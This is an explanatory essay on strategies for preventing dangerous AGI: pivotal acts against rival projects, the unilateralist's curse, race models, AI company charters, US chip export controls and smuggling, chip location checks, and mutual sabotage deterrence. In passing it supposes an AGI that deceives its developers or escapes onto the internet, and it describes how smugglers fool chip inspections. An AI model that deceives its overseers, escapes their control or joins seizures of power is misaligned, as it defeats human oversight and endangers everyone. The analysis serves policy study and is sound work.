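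Barten, who runs an organisation that warns the public about existential risks, proposes an act that would leave society free to decide whether to restrict AI. An aligned superintelligence on the verge of rapid self-improvement would demonstrate its power without harming anyone, explain the danger and how regulation could contain it, and then switch itself off. This avoids lasting suppression, but somebody would still have to align a superintelligence first, and a vivid demonstration might persuade some governments to race for the same power. After the shutdown, safety would depend on many states and companies acting on the warning, so the single act would only start a pivotal process.

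Yudkowsky now campaigns for a treaty. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that stopping one executive, researcher or company would not change where AI is heading. If Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him, and if a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy its unused chips. A ban in one country would not protect its citizens from a superintelligence built in another. He argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of the people. He therefore concludes that any force must be "uniform and universal", and he wants states to apply it under rules that people can learn in advance and avoid breaking. His earlier argument made an exception for an actor that already had an aligned AGI, but he writes that humanity does not currently know how to safely build anything vastly smarter than itself.

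## What does planning a pivotal act do to rivals and colleagues?

Critch argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that planning to disable every other AGI project does harm even if nobody carries out the plan, because staff, partners and competitors react to it.

He had in mind an institution that plans to shut down all other AGI projects by force, either itself or through an ally it will choose later. By force he meant methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication, even if they injure no one. The institution might wipe competitors' data, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, generate media campaigns to get them shut down by law, or demonstrate a frightening power and then bargain.

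A project planning a pivotal act has to hire people who will at least tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch expected them to distrust neighbouring institutions, which would then stop wanting to work with them. Trust within the team would also fall as the team grew. Some new recruits would disagree with the official view, some colleagues would leave for other laboratories, and people would start to suspect each other of turning against the plan. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch described the problem from a chief executive's point of view. The company would be giving power to developers willing to override other people's property rights for the greater good. One of them might decide that the greater good required leaving with a thumb drive and using an AGI against the company.

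If the team obtained a powerful technology, its members would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could shut them down or prepare a defence. Critch thought this would make it hard to stop them from doing something rash that increased the danger.

Critch expected departing staff to carry news of the plan to other laboratories. Those laboratories would then have more reason to build AGI first, to keep some control over the future and apply their own ideas about safety. They would also fear for their physical safety, since a raid on their hardware might go wrong. Critch expected frightened competitors to take more risks. These are predictions, and he gave no example of a laboratory that had tried such a plan. He wrote with relief that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to believe in pivotal acts.

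### A gap in the argument for force

Critch had heard the same argument for such plans from dozens of people, and at least a dozen of them stood by it when he pressed them. Its two premises, which are close to Yudkowsky's, are that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group builds a safe AGI but lets other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe one. The conclusion is that the first group should use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware.

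Critch accepted both premises but wanted the second to say "the world allows" instead of "the group allows". With that change, the premises imply that somebody must stop the other projects, but not that the first group must. He added that a company approaching AGI will probably develop other surprising abilities first. It can show them to influential outsiders who hadn't believed they were possible, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

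Defenders replied that they had considered the outsiders and thought them very unlikely to act. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that assigning a job to the United Nations is little use without a way to make it care. The argument Critch heard leaves out the premise that nobody else will act in time. If that premise is true, and the first group's attack would work, the conclusion is much harder to reject. The two sides disagree about whether the premise is true, and Wentworth's comparison with gain-of-function research was one reason to think it is.

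### Who should hold the emergency switch?

Critch thought humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as the pulse devices in his "AI immune system". He called this "Idea A" (for "alright"). People might use the devices against an AGI that had escaped onto the internet, or against a country that was developing AGI recklessly. He thought the devices would be much better than explosives or brainwashing campaigns. He opposed "Idea B" (for "bad"), which is that the teams developing AGI should be the ones planning to build these weapons.

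Under Idea B, a company would be the enforcer against its own competitors, who could never be sure whether it was acting for safety or for advantage. The company would also be asking an AGI that might be deceiving it to design or carry out an attack. An agency that built no AI would avoid both problems.

Yudkowsky said that Idea A sounded obviously impossible in real life, and that he would change how he talked about pivotal acts if Critch achieved it. The idea might also frighten governments. A commenter on Critch's later essay suspected that a pulse device able to reach distant computers would effectively be a missile. If the United States operated it and the suspected rogue AI was in China or Russia, a false alarm could lead to an attack on a nuclear power. Taking the switch away from AI companies would remove the commercial rivalry, but other states would still have to agree on who could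 use it and when.

Some commenters considered a compromise in which an AGI project would ask governments to act and keep Idea B in reserve. One objected that the project would have to keep calculating when to stop waiting, and might decide to attack quite early. Its rivals would also know about the reserve plan, so much of the fear would remain.

### Weighing the harm against the chance of success

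Wentworth thought that the better odds of success from acting alone outweighed these problems. A simple formula gives the most harm a plan could do and still be better than no plan. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe without the plan, and *q* the chance that the plan ends the danger. Suppose that if it doesn't, the fear, racing and accidents it causes raise the chance of catastrophe to *r* + *d*. The overall chance of catastrophe with the plan is then (1 − *q*)(*r* + *d*), which is lower than *r* only if *d* is less than *qr*/(1 − *q*).

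If *r* is 50% and *q* is 20%, the plan is worthwhile as long as *d* is below 12.5 percentage points. If *q* is only 1%, *d* has to stay below about half a point, and a frightened competitor could easily push it higher. But if *r* is 98%, *d* can't exceed two points, so any plan with a better than 2% chance of success is worthwhile whatever harm it does. This helps explain why people who think catastrophe is nearly certain find Critch's warnings less persuasive. In the discussion of his later essay, one critic put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2–5%. A defender of pivotal acts gave about the same odds that, if anything saved the future, it would be a pivotal process.

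The same defender thought that making pivotal acts taboo was a mistake. There may be only a 10% chance that humanity will need one, but if it does, people who have never felt free to discuss the idea will be badly prepared. The defender also pointed out that "safer" can mean less likely to cause harm or less likely to be followed by harm. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, American regulators restricted testing, which reduced the harm tests could do but led to much more harm from the disease.

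Other defenders would not found a project to carry out a pivotal act, but thought that someone who found themselves able to perform one perhaps should. By then, that person would know that AGI had arrived, that rivals were probably close behind, and that existing regulation had failed to stop the project. One commenter proposed a norm that good people in this position should act. The commenter doubted that the norm would speed up the race, because ruthless people could act with or without it, and well-meaning teams should be equally happy for another such team to go first. Such a norm avoids recruiting a team for the purpose, but competitors who knew about it would still wonder whether the leading laboratory meant to follow it. Another commenter thought competitors would wonder even without the norm, and already had so many reasons to race that one more would make little difference.

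Another reply treated technical and political ability as partial substitutes. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need nobody's permission, while an absolute ruler of the world could ban AGI without any AI. Real actors fall between these extremes, and the less they have of one ability, the more they need of the other. This can strengthen Critch's case. If planning a pivotal act drives away allies, the project loses political ability and has to make up for it with a more powerful AI, which is harder to align.

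### When several actors could each do it

The commenter who proposed the norm worried that a team might act before it was sure its AI was aligned, but asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased when they weighed the risks. Even if teams are unbiased, the chance that at least one acts by mistake grows with the number of teams. Suppose a pivotal act would do more harm than good, and five teams are able to carry it out, each with an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 41%. With *N* teams that each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

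*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this effect. It occurs even if everyone wants only the common good and is as likely to underestimate the act's value as to overestimate it. The most optimistic actor decides whether the act happens, just as the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win the auction.

The 41% figure requires the actors' errors to be independent. Since AGI developers use similar methods, their errors probably overlap, as their risks do. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 10%, and with partial overlap it would usually be between 10% and 41%. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that the value of the act doesn't depend on who carries it out. That is doubtful for a pivotal act, because whoever succeeds may control what happens next.

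They propose three remedies:

- The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides.
- Each actor can privately allow for the curse by supposing that everyone else has considered the act and declined, then asking whether it still looks good. In one worked example, an actor on its own should go ahead if its estimate of the value is above zero, but one of four should wait for an estimate a full standard deviation above zero.
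- Each actor can keep its own opinion but defer to the group about what to do, by following existing laws, holding a vote, or acting only if it thinks a majority would approve.

If five actors voted and their errors were independent, a majority would wrongly approve the act less than 1% of the time. Deference has worked at least once in science. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed it under guidelines set at the Asilomar conference the following year.

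Keeping a pivotal act secret rules out most of these remedies. A project can't easily ask its rivals to vote on whether it should destroy their hardware, and explaining its reasoning to them would cause the alarm Critch described. The project could still make the private adjustment, but then the only check on an overconfident team would be its own judgement. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone an act would affect. Because a pivotal act affects everybody, this is a reason to leave the decision to governments or some wider body.

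The curse can also block joint action. If a good agreement needs all five actors to accept it, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the agreement will fail about 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. A pivotal process that could start without every participant would be less vulnerable.

One objection is that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied their peers. The paper's examples include Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. They also describe Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion. He vowed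 to keep this secret, but after war broke out he feared a German bomb and told colleagues. This set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

### How enmity makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the kind of race that worried Critch. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

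In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*, because the team adds a disaster risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). At this safety level, no team benefits from changing its choice, and the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

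With *μ* and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity reduces the chance to zero for two teams and 60% for five. A plan to destroy other teams' hardware would presumably increase enmity, so the model supports Critch's claim that the plan itself is dangerous. But if five teams already have an enmity of 0.9, raising it to 1 only increases the chance of disaster from 78% to 80%, which fits the reply that one more reason to race would make little difference.

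Knowledge about capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and *μ* and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team knows only its own capability or everyone's. This is a problem for Critch's alternative, because a company that demonstrates its abilities to outsiders may also inform its competitors. But the model has no government that could respond to the demonstration, so it includes only the harm. It also ends with the first AI and leaves out less careful builders who might follow, so it can't be used to determine whether preventing them would justify the extra enmity.

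### What AI companies say about being first

A company that tries to build AGI first for safety's sake can speed up the race, even if it has no plans to interfere with its rivals' hardware. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. But it also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger for this would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

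The promise resembles a contract that someone suggested in response to Critch's first essay. Every signatory would stop its own project if the creators of the first AI asked, and those creators would promise to treat the others well. The creators would then need force only against those who refused to cooperate. OpenAI's promise is weaker because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is close enough and shares its values.

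OpenAI's newer principles, from April 2026, do not mention stepping aside, according to Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026). In them, OpenAI acknowledges that it has become a much larger force in the world. The omission gives competitors less reason to count on the promise, though it is not a formal withdrawal, since the charter was still on the company's website in June.

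Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model to behave, gives a different reason for staying at the front. Commercial success lets Anthropic study the most advanced models and influence policy and industry norms. The company would change what others do by persuasion and example, as in a pivotal process, while still competing with them. The constitution also counts an illegitimate seizure of power with AI, including one by Anthropic, among the most catastrophic outcomes. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, highlights a related rule that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even when Anthropic asks.

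If Claude followed that rule reliably, Anthropic could not use it for Idea B without first retraining it. Competitors can read the rule, which may reassure them, but they also know that Anthropic wrote it and could change it. The rule covers only illegitimate power, so Claude might still help a government shut down a dangerous project if the government had lawful authority to do so. That would be much closer to Idea A.

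## What have export controls on AI chips achieved?

Since 2022 the United States has used export controls, which are legal limits on what companies may sell abroad, to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. No real policy has come closer to hardware denial. The government publishes its rules and enforces them through licences, fines and prosecutions, so rivals at least know what it is trying to do. Its aim is narrower than that of a pivotal act. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told a Senate committee that the controls matter for preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages. The controls leave American companies free to build up their own stocks of chips. But the policy tests how well one large state can keep another from getting the hardware that AGI would probably need.

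### The bottlenecks in chipmaking

A leading AI chip has two main components, according to Epoch AI. Logic dies, which are thin pieces of silicon up to about 850 square millimetres each, do the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies, sits beside them and supplies the data. Both rest on an interposer, usually another piece of silicon, which connects them with thousands of tiny wires. If the memory is too slow, the logic dies are idle much of the time.

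Very few companies can make these things. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, identify the main bottlenecks:

- ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic dies. It also dominates the packaging step that joins logic and memory, and no competitor matches its scale there.
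- SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, and Micron, in the United States, produce almost all high-bandwidth memory. (A Chinese company, CXMT, has begun to make some.)

A government with influence over these companies can stop a rival from buying chips and make it very hard for the rival to build its own. The United States has a lot of influence because, as C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) points out, the design of the most advanced AI chips depends on American technology. But it doesn't control ASML or TSMC directly. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, it has worked with allies since 2022, particularly the Netherlands and Japan, to restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. One inducement, described in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, was to exempt countries that adopted similar controls.

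Without EUV machines, China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has to use an older kind of lithography. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. The company could print finer circuits by exposing each layer more times, but this would slow production and raise costs. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

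### Rules and reversals since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of high-performance chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia responded with a weaker chip, the H20, that stayed within the limits, and China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s. In April 2025 the department required a licence for the H20, then lifted the restriction in July. China then restricted H20 imports.

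In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a broader plan, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but it never came into force. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally remove most of it until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

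In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, implemented this in January. It had previously presumed that it would refuse licences. The new policy was case-by-case review with a 50% cap on volume, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Chinese buyers had to screen their customers, and Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export. A parallel proclamation put a 25% duty on US imports of such chips.

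But in late February, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, as Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported. According to AI Central, Chinese customs officers had orders to block the chips. Beijing wanted companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, but the American conditions required the H200s to stay inside China. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still described shipments as highly uncertain and forecast that domestic products would take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026.

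Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. Wise explains in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* that BIS did not count cloud computing as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the government control remote access. BIS then introduced a rule, which came into effect on 19 November, that regulates the chips in the data centre instead of the rental. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

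The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. With that many chips, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting up an order. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. BIS fears that buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand will pass chips on, so the rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to those countries, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

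C4ADS lists the lack of a permanent legal framework among the weaknesses of the controls. One administration, for instance, changed its policy on both the H20 and H200 chips without new legislation. Several bills would limit an administration's freedom to do this or close particular gaps. For example, the AI OVERWATCH Act is intended to restrict the legal routes by which Chinese companies still get advanced American chips, and the MATCH Act is intended to stop the diversion of chipmaking tools.

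### How much computing power China has anyway

About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's share includes chips it makes itself, and would have been considerably smaller without smuggling.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's total. Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers have diverted, then adjusts for false allegations, failed deliveries and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each sells. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are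 fairly close.

Two cases account for about 90% of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. In the other, a Bloomberg investigation suggested that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported tens of thousands more chips than its data centres contained. The largest uncertainty is how many schemes nobody has noticed. Epoch AI considers detection rates between 10% and 80%, and the evidence doesn't show which end of that range is nearer the truth.

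Trade records provide some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

Renting chips remotely could matter more than smuggling them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies could be remotely using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is several times all the compute inside China, but it is only a bound on what might be available after American laboratories have rented their share. Cloud companies don't publish the real number. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot enforce its existing policies properly without requiring these companies to identify their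 customers.

China's own production of AI chips is growing from a low base. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to make 1.5 million in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Huawei's newest chip has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, so this output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output.

Memory is the main constraint on Huawei's chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM will be enough for only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, while half will use slower memory and roughly a third will depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei also obtained smuggled HBM equal to ten times China's domestic supply in 2028, its output would rise to only about 11% of Nvidia's. The restrictions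 on chipmaking equipment and memory may therefore be more effective than those on finished chips, which are easier to smuggle.

### Checking where a chip is

Smuggling is easy partly because the seller usually can't tell where a chip has gone. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that the US government could introduce in about a year. One checks a chip's location by timing how long a signal takes to reach it and return.

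A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message. The chip replies using a unique secret key, so that another chip can't answer for it, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If the round trip takes no more than five milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 500 kilometres away. A landmark in Singapore could confirm that a chip was in the area and not in Shanghai, which is nearly 4,000 kilometres away.

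A slow reply is much less informative, because the chip may be far away or the connection may be poor. Smugglers can add delay to hide a chip's location. They may also be able to make a distant chip look closer by using a fast private fibre line, because a practical test has to allow extra time for the detours that ordinary internet traffic takes. Someone who took control of the landmark could falsify the measurement. Avellar and Grunewald suggest registering every chip at a particular site and placing many landmarks near the countries where diversion is most likely.

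Location checks would cost very little for an industry of this size. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of an H100 at $40,000, so even the higher annual figure would buy only about 300 chips. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

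The method works only once someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network. A theft from a warehouse may go unnoticed until the chips fail to report. Governments would therefore also need other checks. Inspectors could visit data centres, but smugglers might deceive them. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers filled a site with non-working replica servers carrying copied serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment runs. They also suggest demanding the return of randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within a day or two, which would be difficult if the chips were already in China.

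### Delay or prevention?

Defenders of the controls can point to the hardware gap. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Epoch AI's production estimates support the first claim, at least until 2030. The controls also make computing power more expensive for Chinese developers, since smuggled servers can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

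The gap between AI models is much smaller. *US vs China*, an online dashboard, cites a finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by 2.7 percentage points, down from 17.5 to 31.6 points in early 2023. A small gap in test scores can hide a larger one in difficult work, so it is more useful to measure how far behind Chinese models are in time. MIRI's draft agreement put the nearest Chinese company around six months behind. In mid-2026, Astral Codex Ten predicted that freely downloadable models, most of which are Chinese, would match Anthropic's strongest models in another six to twelve months if trends held.

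China can be far behind in chips and only months behind in models because one training run uses a small part of a country's computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, but the data centre could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks at the efficiency typical of H100s. Huawei's less mature software would probably make the run slower.

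Some Chinese companies say they can already manage without imported chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it no longer needs them for large-scale training, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Harder Half*. It claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, which Cunningham examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. The arithmetic is plausible, because if each chip had half the performance of an H100 and ran at the usual efficiency, the cluster could complete 10^26 FLOP in about four months. But Meituan may have commercial and political reasons to sound independent, and one successful run doesn't mean it has enough chips to run as many experiments or serve as many customers as an American rival.

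The evidence so far therefore suggests that the controls can delay China's progress towards AGI but not prevent it. The length of the delay depends on how many chips AGI requires. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* cites estimates that leading training runs could need millions of chips by 2030. If AGI needs that many, Huawei's limited output could hold China back for years. If a few hundred thousand are enough, China already has them, and the controls can only make them more expensive to gather in one place.

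It is also hard to know how much of the shortfall American policy caused, because Beijing turned away H20s and H200s that Washington was willing to sell. Chinese leaders might have wanted domestic chips anyway, but four years of changing American rules gave them a strong reason not to depend on Nvidia. Critics add that the controls harm the companies whose lead they are meant to protect. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* warns that the controls will cripple American makers of chipmaking equipment, and cites a 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that found significant costs for American suppliers. Such losses could weaken the controls over time, since companies that earn less have less to spend on staying ahead.

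### What denial does to a later agreement

Like any other measure that denies a country hardware, the controls could be pivotal only if combined with limits on the country that keeps the chips. But they may make it harder to agree on such limits.

CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* contrasts the controls with the older system, in which many countries agreed on lists of sensitive goods and governments did not use the lists as leverage in negotiations. The United States imposed the 2022 controls by itself, and three years later it offered to relax them in exchange for a payment. After this, Chinese officials might well suspect that a proposal for shared limits on AI was another attempt to keep China behind.

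The controls also encourage secrecy. American Affairs describes a Chinese chip industry of unlisted companies and selective media leaks, whose progress is harder than ever for outsiders to assess. Inspectors under a later agreement would first have to find out how many chips China had. While China still relied on foreign parts, they could learn much of this from the records of ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory companies, but a self-sufficient industry would leave fewer such records. Koopmanschap and Barten think bottlenecks in the existing supply chain make it feasible to track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored facility. If China built its own supply chain, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

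On the other hand, governments are developing export enforcement tools that could also be useful for an international agreement. Avellar and Grunewald expect location checks and audits to help monitor international limits on AI. Astral Codex Ten argues that the January 2026 conditions on sales to China already go a substantial part of the way towards the chip rules in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the US and China. China might still see rules that Washington wrote for Chinese buyers as very different from rules that applied equally to both countries.

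The United States could offer access to better chips, among other things, in return for inspections. Beijing's response to the H200 suggests that chips alone may not be enough, at least if they come with American conditions. The offer will also lose value as Chinese production improves. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

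## Could states hold each other back by threatening sabotage?

A state could threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects instead of keeping chips from it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a standoff based on such threats, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival bidding for AI dominance sabotages the project before it succeeds. If every major power expects this, none has much reason to make such a bid.

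The argument starts from the fear that a state with sole control of a superintelligence might develop weapons that disarm everyone else. Few governments would trust its promises not to use them. The state might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) therefore expect states to prepare sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that overpowering a nuclear-armed country would be technically very demanding, because the attacker would have to reduce the harm from retaliation to a bearable level. But fear could still lead a government to war before it found out whether its rival could do this.

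The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, from covert interference in a project, through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, to hostilities beyond the AI industry. Starting with the lower steps gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough. The standoff doesn't require a treaty, and it has no single winner because any state that makes the threat is exposed to the same threat from others.

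For this to work, states must be able to see each other's projects and damage them. Each must also know roughly what would provoke an attack, and an attack must not lead to general war.

### Can rivals see the critical moment?

The main red line that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and so design their own successors. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis objects that a developer could approach this line in steps too small to justify an attack. A model that is better at programming is also better at AI research, even if nobody built it for that purpose. Developers often can't predict how good their own next model will be, and a foreign government would know even less. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that the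 early stages have arguably begun, because AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering. If so, developers are already approaching the red line gradually, as Abecassis described.

Abecassis thinks a recursion might be over before anyone could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if recursion proved too late.

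AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres, the easiest things to watch, are poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less money and hardware than its American counterparts, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. A government could miss such a breakthrough, or mistake a large purchase of chips for a bid for dominance when the buyer only wanted to offer cloud computing.

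False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of starting a recursion in a given year, and a spy agency would detect a real one 90% of the time but also raise an alarm in 10% of the years without one. An alarm would then have about a 32% chance of being true. A government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about two times in three, but if it waited for confirmation, it might act too late.

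Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a company could start a recursion inside a data centre with no change visible from outside.

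Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could demand them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't yet observe. Spying might let states observe enough to make the threat credible. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, though China's are probably harder to infiltrate than America's.

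### How long would sabotage delay a project?

Large AI projects are vulnerable for now. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. But the damage may not last, because developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version.

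Destroying the chips would delay a country for longer, but the length of the delay would depend on the country. The world's factories could replace lost chips within months, and American companies could buy many of the replacements, though they would also have to rebuild the data centres. China would need more than two years to replace its whole stock from Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. China, which is already behind, therefore has more to fear from this threat than the United States does.

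Attacks on nuclear programmes are the best historical evidence. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied and Iraq had not yet started up. Iraq never rebuilt it. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources for *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), concluded that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. A decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, and it took the 1991 Gulf War and intrusive inspections to stop the programme.

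Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in about 2009 and 2010. Abecassis notes that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. Obama administration officials estimated that it set Iran back by eighteen months to two years. Some experts doubted this, because Iran replaced the machines and kept adding to its stock of enriched uranium.

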